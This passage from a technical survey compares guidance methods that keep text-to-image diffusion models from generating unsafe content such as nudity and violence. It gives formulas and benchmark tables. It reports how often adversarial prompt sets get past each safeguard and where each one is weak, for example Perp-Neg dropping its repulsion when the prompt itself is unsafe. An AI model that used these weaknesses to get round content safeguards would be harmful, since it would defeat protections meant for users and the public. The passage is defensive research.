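where $\lambda$ is a multiplier. Koulischer and colleagues approximated the joint score $s_{p,-}$ by $s_-$, the score for the unsafe concept alone. Choi and colleagues found that this brought little benefit. One likely reason is guidance collapse, since $s_-$ and $s_p$ nearly coincide when the user's prompt is itself unsafe. Choi and colleagues replaced the joint score with $s_p + s_- - s_0$, which turns the bracket into $s_- - s_0$. The method is then negative prompting with an adaptive weight, so comparing the two isolates the weight fairly well.

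The attack success rates for nudity, with fixed negative prompting first and the adaptive version second, were:

| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.8% / 22.5% | 18.3% / 18.3% | 45.3% / 13.9% | 30.49 / 30.79 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 20.5% / 14.6% | 14.1% / 9.9% | 6.4% / 2.9% | 31.71 / 31.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 13.9% / 13.2% | 20.4% / 18.3% | 9.0% / 2.4% | 31.72 / 31.78 |

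The adaptive weight did at least as well as the fixed weight in all nine comparisons, though the two were about equal on three Ring-A-Bell sets. The gain was larger for violence, where the rates on three sets of attack prompts fell from 63–76% with the fixed weight to 35–40% with the adaptive weight.

The adaptive weight did not consistently protect harmless content better than the fixed weight, although that was its purpose. Its FID against the original model's images was worse on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (56.0 versus 51.7) and XL (50.3 versus 44.8), and slightly better on Stable Diffusion 3. When Choi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, thirty people recognised it in 30% of images with the adaptive weight and 38% with the fixed weight, but their accuracy on four other painters' styles was also lower with the adaptive weight (72% versus 82%).

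These results also depend on a temperature of 1.5. Choi and colleagues, who propose a competing method, report what happened on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at other settings:

| Temperature | Multiplier | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 51.7% | 43.7% | 72.8% | 31.27 | 53.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 64.2% | 52.1% | 87.6% | 31.38 | 52.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 33.1% | 29.6% | 25.6% | 31.01 | 54.7 |
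| 1.5 | 1 | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 12.6% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 30.53 | 57.3 |

When the multiplier was raised at a low temperature, more attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues explain that for text concepts the estimated probability rarely approaches 1, so the odds stay near zero and even a large multiplier has little effect. Raising the temperature blocked more attacks, but harmless images matched their captions less well and often came out saturated or blurred. At a temperature of 2, the CLIP score was close to that of fixed negative prompting, and far fewer attacks succeeded.

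### Objections and concessions

For text, $u$ is hard to define because "not nudity", unlike "not a 0", is not one coherent class. The prior is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every concept, although the true share for a given prompt could be close to 0 or 1.

The odds also magnify errors when $u$ is near 1. They are 9 at $u = 0.9$, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. In the exact two-class formula, these large weights do no harm because $s_- - s_0$ shrinks in proportion as the odds grow, so the product stays moderate. But a neural network's prediction errors do not shrink with that difference, so at $u = 0.99$ they are multiplied by 99.

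Clamping limits the weight but lets more attacks succeed. When Choi and colleagues lowered the cap from 100 to 50 at a temperature of 1.5, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 13.9% to 39.1%, while the CLIP score on harmless captions improved from 30.79 to 31.24. A cap has an effect only when the weight would exceed it, so many of the attacks blocked at the higher cap must have involved weights above 50, which correspond to an estimated probability above 98% that the sample is unsafe. At this temperature, the adaptive weight can therefore be negligible on some samples and very large on others.

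Chang and colleagues object that the method removes overlapping concepts too weakly. It reliably avoids the unwanted condition only if $u$ is close to 1 for everything that satisfies the condition. In their toy dataset of red and blue points, fixed repulsion from red displaced the blue clusters. The adaptive method left those clusters in place but also kept samples in the cluster that mixed both colours. If half of such a cluster is red, $1-u$ is 0.5 and the cluster keeps half its weight.

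That is correct when each point is either red or blue, because the blue half should remain. But it leaves an image that satisfies both a harmless prompt and an unsafe one too likely, at half its original probability. A multiplier of 3 would reduce the factor to about 0.13, but it would also bring back the overshoot of strong guidance.

*VSF* notes that the weight varies from step to step but not between regions of the image, so a small unsafe detail triggers a push on the entire picture.

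Koulischer and colleagues come closest to conceding the first objection. They tune separately for each text prompt, which suggests that the estimate does not transfer easily from fixed classes to open-ended concepts. The 2026 paper lists neither the magnified errors nor the overlapping concepts among its limitations.

Koulischer and colleagues concede that the estimate changes only after the sample has changed. They call this a shortcoming for avoiding a class, because the estimate should ideally alter the next step before unwanted content appears. The delay matters most in masked text models, which never revise a word after filling it in. If such a model fills in an unwanted word, such as "wine", the estimate rises too late to prevent it. Images change more gradually, so a sampler may still have time to remove an object that has begun to form if the estimate rises early enough.

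## Limiting repulsion by comparing the model's predictions

Dynamic Negative Guidance needs the probability that a sample is unsafe, which is hard to estimate for an open-ended text concept. Other methods instead set the repulsion from differences between the model's predictions. They use up to three noise predictions at each step: $\hat\epsilon_0$ without a prompt, $\hat\epsilon_p$ under the user's prompt and $\hat\epsilon_-$ under an unsafe prompt. Contrastive guidance with separate weights already computes all three, so comparing them adds almost no computation. The guidance formulas have the same form for noise predictions as for scores.

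### Safe Latent Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which is an array of numbers. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, give each of these numbers its own repulsion weight:

$$\hat\epsilon_0 + w\,\big(\hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_0 - \mu\,(\hat\epsilon_- - \hat\epsilon_0)\big).$$

The factor $\mu$ multiplies the unsafe direction element by element. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th element of $\hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_-$, then

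$$\mu_i = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; a\,|d_i|) & \text{if } d_i < \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $a$ is a large scale. (The published equation has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap that prevents artefacts, which only a minimum provides.)

The rule treats an element as dangerous when its value under the user's prompt is below its value under the unsafe prompt, or only slightly above it. At $a = 1{,}000$, a difference of 0.001 is enough to give an element the full weight of 1, so in practice each weight is either 0 or 1. With a threshold of 1, nearly every element has a weight of 1, and the formula becomes $\hat\epsilon_0 + w(\hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_-)$, which is equal-weight contrastive guidance.

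This test is crude because it depends on the sign of the difference. If an element is 0.1 under the user's prompt and 0.2 under the unsafe one, the rule applies repulsion. If the values are −0.1 and −0.2, it does not, although only the signs have changed. At a threshold of 0, about half the elements probably pass for any prompt, safe or unsafe.

The sampler also has a warm-up period, during which it applies no repulsion so that the composition of the image can form first. Momentum adds a running average of earlier pushes to the current one, which strengthens the push on elements that the rule keeps moving in the same direction. This average builds up even during the warm-up. If the push before momentum stays constant, a momentum scale of 0.3 eventually makes it 1.4 times as strong, and a scale of 0.5 doubles it.

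Schramowski and colleagues used one general unsafe prompt, a list of 20 terms from "hate" to "cruelty", and offered four presets of increasing strength. In their examples, the weak preset removed small blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it suppressed nudity in plainly pornographic images but not in oil paintings. The medium preset often put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two stronger presets often put the figure in something closer to a dress.

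### The I2P test

To measure the effect, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) from prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched the image-sharing site Lexica for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They collected up to 250 prompts per keyword and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would miss almost all of them.

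They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. For nudity, only exposed genitalia counted. They measured FID separately, on ordinary captions.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $a$ | Threshold $\theta$ | Momentum scale | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
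| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

The replacement form of negative prompting, with the same 20 terms, gave 18%. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompting works less well than their method, but this is true only of the two stronger presets. The medium preset did about as well, and the weak one did much worse. The researchers also estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag about as many images as were still flagged under the maximum preset, so the benchmark can't detect much improvement below that preset's 9%.

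FID worsened steadily as the presets became stronger. In a user study, people judged the guided image equal to or better than the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons. Because these figures include ties, they are weak evidence that people preferred the guided images.

A second experiment measured bias, using the prompt "\<country\> body" for 50 countries. Without a safeguard, 35% of the images on average showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The strong preset lowered the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to about 12%. Countries with higher rates without the safeguard still tended to have higher rates with it (a rank correlation of 0.52).

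Schramowski and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Its overall rate of inappropriate images on I2P was 40%, no better than the older model's, though its rate on the sexual prompts was 29%, compared with 35% for the older model. The maximum preset cut the overall rate to 10%, so guidance during sampling was much more effective on this benchmark than filtering the training data for one kind of content.

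I2P prompts come from ordinary users. Against the adversarial prompts that Choi and colleagues used, even the maximum preset let most attacks through.

### Perp-Neg

*Safe Latent Diffusion* uses the comparison to choose which parts of the latent to push, while Perp-Neg uses a comparison to choose the direction of the push. Perp-Neg addresses wanted and unwanted prompts that share content, where pushing away from the unwanted prompt also pushes away from the wanted one.

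Ordinary negative guidance assumes that the positive and negative prompts are independent given the image. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2023) gives examples where this assumption fails. The prompts asked for an armchair, sunglasses, a crown or a horse, and the negative prompt mentioned the same object along with an unwanted feature. Stable Diffusion removed the object altogether.

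Let $a_+ = \hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_0$ be the direction toward the user's prompt and $a_- = \hat\epsilon_- - \hat\epsilon_0$ the direction toward the unwanted one. Perp-Neg splits $a_-$ into a part parallel to $a_+$ and a part perpendicular to it, and repels only from the perpendicular part:

$$\hat\epsilon_0 + w_+ a_+ - w_-\left(a_- - \frac{\langle a_+, a_-\rangle}{\lVert a_+\rVert^2}\,a_+\right).$$

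Take $a_+ = (1, 0)$ and $a_- = (0.8, 0.6)$, with both weights equal to 2. Ordinary contrastive guidance gives

$$2\,(1,0) - 2\,(0.8,0.6) = (0.4,\,-1.2),$$

so most of the pull toward the user's prompt has gone. At a repulsion weight of 3, the first component falls to −0.4, and the sampler moves away from what the user asked for. Perp-Neg removes the parallel part $(0.8, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0.6)$, and gives

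$$2\,(1,0) - 2\,(0,0.6) = (2,\,-1.2).$$

The pull toward the user's prompt keeps its full strength at any repulsion weight. When there are several negative prompts, the method makes each one perpendicular to the user's prompt and subtracts them all.

If every output is either safe or unsafe, and the positive prompt is the safe class, the two-class identity implies that the attraction and repulsion terms lie along the same line. Perp-Neg then removes the whole repulsion term, leaving only attraction. Perp-Neg is useful when the model also generates unlabelled content, because the unsafe score then has a component perpendicular to attraction, and Perp-Neg keeps only that component of the repulsion.

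Perp-Neg is weak as a safety method when the user's prompt is unsafe, because $a_+$ and $a_-$ are then nearly parallel and the projection removes nearly all of the repulsion. In the extreme case, $a_+ = a_-$, ordinary equal-weight guidance cancels to the unconditional prediction, while Perp-Neg pulls at full strength toward the unsafe prompt. Armandpour and colleagues present this behavior as an advantage because in their setting the user's prompt describes what should appear.

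The Perp-Neg paper applies its method to text-to-3D generation rather than safety. In this setting, an image model guides the construction of a 3D object. The results often show the Janus problem, such as an animal with faces on several sides, because the image model tends to draw faces from the front. Negative prompts that name the wrong views reduce the problem. Perp-Neg protects the prompt's direction by constraining the direction of the repulsion, but the developer must still choose the repulsion's strength. *Instant3D* (2023) reports that this weight is critical to Perp-Neg's success, and replaces the fixed value with one that rises with the severity of the Janus problem in each sample.

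### ContrastiveCFG

Chang and colleagues designed ContrastiveCFG so that repulsion weakens by itself as a sample moves away from the unwanted content. They treat guidance as a classification problem. As in Dynamic Negative Guidance, a prompt moves the centre of the Gaussian from which a random sampler draws each new sample. One can therefore ask whether a candidate noise prediction $\epsilon$ fits the Gaussian with the prompt $c$ or the one without it. Because the two have the same variance, the probability that it belongs to the first is

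$$P(\epsilon) = \frac{e^{-\tau\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_c\rVert^2}}{e^{-\tau\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_c\rVert^2} + e^{-\tau\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_0\rVert^2}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability changes with distance. In theory, $\tau$ depends on the noise level, but Chang and colleagues found that a constant was sufficient.

A contrastive loss rewards the right answer to this question. For a wanted prompt the loss is $-\log P$, and for an unwanted one it is $-\log(1-P)$. The log odds of $P$ change at the constant rate $2\tau(\hat\epsilon_c - \hat\epsilon_0)$, so the gradients of the two losses are

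$$-2\tau\,(1-P)\,(\hat\epsilon_c - \hat\epsilon_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\tau\,P\,(\hat\epsilon_c - \hat\epsilon_0).$$

The sampler starts from the unconditional prediction, $\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_0$, and takes one step down the gradient. At that point $P = 1/(1+e^{\tau d^2})$, where $d = \lVert\hat\epsilon_c - \hat\epsilon_0\rVert$ is the distance between the predictions. Absorbing the step size into the guidance weights leaves two multipliers:

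$$m_+ = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\tau d_+^2}}, \qquad m_- = \frac{2}{1+e^{\tau d_-^2}}.$$

The first multiplies the attraction and uses the distance $d_+$ for the wanted prompt. The second multiplies the repulsion and uses the distance $d_-$ for the unwanted one. Both equal 1 when the distance is zero. As the distance grows, $m_+$ rises toward 2, so attraction stays close to ordinary classifier-free guidance, while $m_-$ falls to zero:

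| Distance ($\tau = 1$) | $m_+$ | $m_-$ | Repulsive push, $m_- d$ | Fixed-weight push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 3 |

The push peaks at a distance of about 0.86 and then vanishes, whereas a fixed weight pushes harder the further apart the predictions are.

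In the two-class case, this distance is a rough substitute for the safe posterior. Since $s_0 - s_- = r(s_+ - s_-)$, the unsafe and unconditional predictions are close when $r$ is low, meaning the sample is probably unsafe. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with means 1 and −1, the distance is $2r$ when $\sigma_t = 1$. With $\tau = 1$, the repulsion keeps 98% of its weight at $r = 0.1$ and 7.5% at $r = 0.9$.

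The substitute is imperfect because the distance also depends on how different the classes are. Near pure noise, all predictions nearly agree, so the weight is close to 1 whether or not the concept will appear. (The difference it multiplies is small at that stage too.)

The temperature $\tau$ is also specific to each model. Chang and colleagues used 0.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.1 for Stable Diffusion XL. For Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, they compared velocities instead of noise predictions and used 0.0005. If $\tau$ is too low, the method becomes fixed negative prompting again and does the same damage, and if it is too high, there is no repulsion.

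ContrastiveCFG has no known closed-form target density, a limitation that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments can therefore show only whether its samples look good and avoid the unwanted content. Dynamic Negative Guidance is designed to sample from the base distribution with the unsafe outputs removed, so experiments on synthetic data can compare its samples with that distribution.

### Similar classes and overlapping prompts

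The ImageNet test mentioned earlier compares five ways of repelling from one class while pulling toward a similar one. Chang and colleagues drew 100 pairs of classes that share a parent category in the WordNet dictionary, such as a Samoyed and a Pomeranian or a racing car and a sports car. They generated 100 images per pair and had a separate classifier label them. The last column gives a Fréchet distance, which works like FID but uses features from another network, DINOv2. Lower values are better.

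| Method | In the wanted class | Avoided the unwanted class | Product | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 49.59% | 99.96% | 49.57% | 457 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77.85% | 99.45% | 77.42% | 246 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 83.07% | 98.86% | 82.12% | 215 |
| Perp-Neg | 85.44% | 99.58% | 85.08% | 215 |
| ContrastiveCFG | 91.01% | 99.32% | 90.39% | 191 |

All five methods avoided the unwanted class almost completely, but they differed in how much of the wanted class they kept. ContrastiveCFG did clearly best on this measure. The accompanying text says that Perp-Neg did worst on it, which contradicts the table. If even rare failures are serious, the second column matters more. It shows that about 4 of the 10,000 images made with negative prompting belonged to the unwanted class, compared with about 68 for ContrastiveCFG.

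The table also gives only one setting per method. *Safe Latent Diffusion*'s settings matched its weak preset, so a stronger setting might have ranked differently. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Chang and colleagues varied the guidance weight, ContrastiveCFG had a better trade-off between FID and removal than negative prompting or Dynamic Negative Guidance.

For text-to-image models they built PIE-Bench-Neg, the set of harmless editing prompts on which SAFREE had satisfied both prompts slightly more often than negative prompting. It has 560 pairs, made from an existing image-editing benchmark by turning the difference between two descriptions into a negative prompt. One positive prompt, for instance, is "a bee illustration on a paper", with "leaves, flower" as the negative. GPT-4o-mini listed the elements of each prompt and counted how many appeared in the image. The overall score rewards images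 that follow the positive prompt and leave out the negative one:

| Method | SD 1.5: positive | SD 1.5: negative (lower is better) | SD 1.5: overall | SDXL: positive | SDXL: negative (lower is better) | SDXL: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 0.798 | 0.085 | 0.730 | 0.890 | 0.109 | 0.793 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 0.845 | 0.112 | 0.748 | 0.904 | 0.139 | 0.779 |
| Perp-Neg | 0.846 | 0.094 | 0.766 | 0.916 | 0.119 | 0.807 |
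| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.849 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.919 | 0.115 | 0.813 |
| ContrastiveCFG | 0.854 | 0.089 | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.114 | 0.812 |

ContrastiveCFG was slightly ahead overall on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Safe Latent Diffusion led by less than a tenth of a percentage point on Stable Diffusion XL, so the two methods are practically equal there. On Stable Diffusion 3, ContrastiveCFG scored 0.849 and negative prompting 0.835, though negative prompting removed slightly more of the unwanted content. These differences are much smaller than those seen with ImageNet classes.

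Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons why fixed repulsion does less harm with text prompts. First, text-to-image models learn their distributions imperfectly, so extra guidance often improves an image before it starts to damage it. Second, thousands of texts can describe the same image, so the probability of any particular text is always small. Dividing by that probability distorts the distribution less than dividing by the probability of a class, which can be near 1.

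Negative prompting still did damage in individual cases. A negative prompt for strawberries removed every red fruit, and in five hand-picked cases almost a fifth of the images made with negative prompting no longer satisfied the positive prompt. ContrastiveCFG also sometimes fails by removing only some of the attributes in a negative prompt. When the unwanted feature is a matter of degree, its repulsion can fade too early and leave a borderline image. Such images would matter for nudity, but neither ImageNet nor PIE-Bench-Neg tests for unsafe content.

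### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues designed Concept Removal Guidance for unsafe prompts. The method estimates how strongly the unsafe concept is present and does nothing while the estimate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it calculates the smallest change to the prediction that would bring the estimate back down.

The presence of an unsafe concept $c_-$ in images made for the user's prompt $c_p$ is the average of $\log p(c_- \mid x_0)$ over those images. By Bayes' rule,

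$$\log p(c_- \mid x_0) = \log p(c_-) + \log\frac{p(x_0 \mid c_-)}{p(x_0)}.$$

The first term is the same for every user's prompt, so Choi and colleagues drop it. Dividing both densities in the second term by $p(x_0 \mid c_p)$ and averaging gives a difference of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

$$D\big(p(x_0 \mid c_p)\,\Vert\,p(x_0)\big) - D\big(p(x_0 \mid c_p)\,\Vert\,p(x_0 \mid c_-)\big).$$

The result is large when the prompt's images are far from the model's ordinary output and close to unsafe output.

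At each sampling step, both divergences compare Gaussians with the same variance and different centres. The divergence between two such Gaussians is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, which here means the squared distance between noise predictions. One step therefore contributes a multiple of

$$\lVert\hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_0\rVert^2 - \lVert\hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_-\rVert^2.$$

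This is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the unsafe prediction than to the unconditional one.

The method needs an estimate before the image is finished. It combines the average contribution of past steps, $H$, with a look-ahead term based on the current clean estimates. For a candidate prediction $\epsilon$, the presence score is

$$C(\epsilon) = \frac{k}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_0\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_-\rVert^2\Big) + H,$$

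where a higher $k$ gives the look-ahead more influence. When the squares are expanded, the terms in $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$ cancel, so the score is linear in $\epsilon$. With $\Delta = \hat\epsilon_- - \hat\epsilon_0$, moving the prediction by $-\Delta$ lowers the score by exactly $k\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$.

The predictions with a score of at most $\theta$ therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way across it is perpendicular, along $-\Delta$. If the user's prediction already meets the threshold, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the smallest sufficient correction is

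$$\epsilon^* = \hat\epsilon_p - \frac{C(\hat\epsilon_p) - \theta}{k\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\;\Delta.$$

For example, let $\hat\epsilon_0 = (0,0)$ and $\hat\epsilon_- = (1,0)$, with $k = 2$, $H = 0$ and $\theta = 0$. The boundary is the line halfway between the two predictions. A user's prediction of $(0.3, 0.9)$ is on the safe side, so the method does not change it. A prediction of $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a score of 0.6, so the correction weight is 0.3 and the result is $(0.5, 0.6)$, which is on the boundary.

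In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by about 1.8, making it larger than the smallest change that meets the threshold. This would take the example to $(0.26, 0.6)$, well past the boundary.

### Attacks blocked and quality kept

Concept Removal Guidance had the following attack success rates for nudity, with the same unsafe phrases as the earlier methods. The CLIP score and FID were measured on harmless captions, and the unguarded model's CLIP score is in brackets.

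| Model and sampler | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, random | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 (31.10) | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, deterministic | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 31.30 (31.40) | 17.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, random | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 32.07 (32.13) | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, random | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 31.78 (31.90) | 35.5 |

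All of these attack success rates are lower than negative prompting's. With the random samplers, Dynamic Negative Guidance had a lower attack success rate only on MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.4 (13.9%). The two methods tied on the same set with Stable Diffusion 3, where Dynamic Negative Guidance had a slightly better FID (34.1 against 35.5). On the three Ring-A-Bell sets, between 1% and 2% of attacks succeeded.

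The gain in quality over negative prompting depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method's FID was much better (36.1 against 51.7), but on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, the two methods had almost equal FIDs. On a second set of 1,632 harmless prompts, the difference for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was similar (25.1 against 40.9).

The results across thresholds are more informative than any single setting. All the rows below use Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the random sampler:

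| Setting | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| Threshold 0, multiplier 1.8 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 30.42 | 52.1 |
| Threshold 15, multiplier 1.8 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 13.4% | 30.67 | 42.5 |
| Threshold 30, multiplier 1.8 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.1 |
| Threshold 45, multiplier 1.8 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 21.4% | 30.99 | 31.2 |
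| Threshold 30, multiplier 1.4 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 41.7% | 31.04 | 32.5 |

At a threshold of 0, Concept Removal Guidance reduces quality as much as negative prompting does but stops far more attacks. This is good evidence that the comparison applies repulsion where it is needed, since a method that only pushed harder would reduce quality more.

The last row supports the theory less well. Lowering the multiplier from 1.8 to 1.4 raises the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16.4% to 41.7%, and the smallest correction, with a multiplier of 1, would presumably let even more attacks through. The presence score works well for deciding when to push, but the strength of the push depends largely on a tuned constant. The look-ahead also matters. With $k = 2$ instead of 16, and the threshold scaled to match, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 39.0%.

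The choice of unsafe phrases also makes the results look somewhat better. Choi and colleagues selected the phrases that had the highest presence scores in images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, then tested the method on those same two sets. With eight keywords suggested by the language model Grok instead, the attack success rate rose to 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion, and fell slightly to 4.9% on UnlearnDiff. Negative prompting with the same keywords still had much higher rates (33.1%, 42.3% and 17.6%). The selected phrases also helped other methods. For example, SAFREE's rate on P4D fell from 52.9% to 42.3% with them.

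For violence, 25% to 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with 35% to 40% for Dynamic Negative Guidance. When Choi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, thirty people recognised it in 26% of the images. They identified the other painters' styles with 82% accuracy, no lower than with the unguarded model. Automated judges disagreed about the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, recognised Van Gogh in 15% of these images and in 5% of those from Dynamic Negative Guidance, although that method did more damage to the other styles.

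A presence score covers only the concept it is built for. With the score set up for nudity, between 87% and 91% of violence attacks still succeeded. Checking both concepts lowered the success rate of violence attacks to between 22% and 26% and kept that of P4D attacks at 4.6%, but worsened FID on harmless captions to 43.2. Generating an image took 3.2 seconds without a safeguard, 4.8 seconds when checking one concept and 6.4 seconds when checking two.

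### What counts as evidence of danger

The rules compare different predictions, so they can give opposite results for the same sample. Let $\hat\epsilon_0 = (0,0)$ and $\hat\epsilon_- = (1,0)$ again, and consider two user prompts. One is plainly unsafe, and its prediction is $(1,0)$, the same as the unsafe prediction. The other is unrelated, and its prediction is $(0,1)$. The table gives the weight on repulsion under each rule as a fraction of the developer's chosen weight. The last row instead gives the weight before the multiplier, because that rule sets the weight itself.

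| Rule | Evidence of danger | Unsafe prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion ($\theta = 0.01$) | An element under the user's prompt is below the unsafe value, or barely above it | 0 | 1 |
| Perp-Neg | None: it repels from whatever the user's prompt does not share | 0 | 1 |
| ContrastiveCFG ($\tau = 1$) | The unsafe prediction is close to the unconditional one | 0.54 | 0.54 |
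| Concept Removal Guidance ($\theta = 0$) | The user's prediction is closer to the unsafe one than to the unconditional one | 0.5 | 0 |

Safe Latent Diffusion and Perp-Neg push away from the unsafe concept when the user asks for something else, but stop when the user asks for the unsafe concept itself. This is reasonable if the unsafe content is accidental, as in much of I2P, but not if the user wants it. In Safe Latent Diffusion, the repulsion easily returns, because at the medium preset a difference of −0.001 between the predictions in an element is enough to restore that element's full weight. In Perp-Neg, the repulsion disappears by design, and no setting changes this.

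ContrastiveCFG gives the same weight in both cases because the user's prompt affects its repulsion only indirectly, through the image being generated. If the unsafe prompt describes a very specific scene, its prediction could stay far from the unconditional one even while a milder version of the same content appears. The repulsion would then fade when it should not.

Concept Removal Guidance is the only one of the four that pushes in the first case and not in the second, which fits its results on adversarial prompts. Its strongest sign of danger is agreement between the user's prediction and the unsafe one, which Jain and colleagues call guidance collapse. However, its threshold needs retuning for each model. Choi and colleagues used 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3, with a much larger $k$ for the last. They caution that the score measures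 the presence of the named concept, not whether an image is harmful.

All four rules get their unsafe direction from text phrases. If those phrases don't describe the content that is forming, $\hat\epsilon_-$ points the wrong way, and comparing predictions cannot correct it.

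## Repelling from example images

Some content has no phrase that could serve as a negative prompt. Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings". The prompt names no painter, but the model imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. A developer who had not foreseen this would have had no reason to list Munch in a negative prompt. In another case, a prompt containing a real woman's name made the model reproduce a photograph of her from its training data. Repelling from her name would work against the whole request, when the aim is only to avoid copying the photograph. As Takagi and Sugiyama note, a model has no conditional score for such copyrighted or memorised content, so the developer has to specify it with a set of images.

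Kim and colleagues used Safe Denoiser to repel samples from example images. Repelling from four versions of *The Scream* removed Munch's style from the output but kept Barbie. Repelling from ten photographs of a woman produced a new picture with similar hair and clothes. Each result is a single illustration, and the researchers acknowledge that the field lacks a standard measure of privacy.

### Safe Denoiser

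The method assumes that every training image is either safe or unsafe. Let $\hat x_+$ be the clean estimate that a perfect model would make if only the safe images existed, and $\hat x_-$ the one it would make from the unsafe images alone. The two-class identity holds for clean estimates as well as for scores. Solving it for the safe estimate, with $r$ again the safe posterior, gives the theorem behind the method:

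$$\hat x_+ = \hat x_0 + \frac{1-r}{r}\,(\hat x_0 - \hat x_-).$$

The weight is the odds that the noisy sample is unsafe, as in Dynamic Negative Guidance. In a two-dimensional test, halving this weight left some samples in the unsafe region, while doubling it also emptied the safe area around that region.

Dynamic Negative Guidance gets its unsafe prediction from the model. Safe Denoiser computes $\hat x_-$ from $N$ unsafe images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$:

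$$\hat x_- \approx \frac{\sum_n k_n\,x^{(n)}}{\sum_n k_n}, \qquad k_n = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x^{(n)}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

The factor $k_n$, called a kernel, is large when adding noise to image $n$ could plausibly have produced the current sample. The formula is exact if these $N$ images make up all of the unsafe content. For a broader concept, the images are only a sample of what the model should avoid.

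The odds are harder to compute, because they require comparing the noisy sample with all the safe training images, of which there may be billions. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the odds with the average kernel value $\bar k$ times a constant $\eta$ that the developer sets:

$$\hat x_{\text{safe}} = \hat x_0 + \eta\,\bar k\,(\hat x_0 - \hat x_-).$$

This weight grows as the sample approaches the unsafe images, but it doesn't depend on how many safe images are nearby. A portrait that resembles one unsafe image and thousands of safe ones would probably be safe, but the sampler could still push it away strongly.

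In the text-to-image experiments, the method acts only at the highest 22% of noise levels, or about 11 of 50 steps. Later in sampling, the average of unsafe images acts like structured noise and spoils fine detail. The method also sets any weight below a threshold to zero, and intermediate thresholds worked best.

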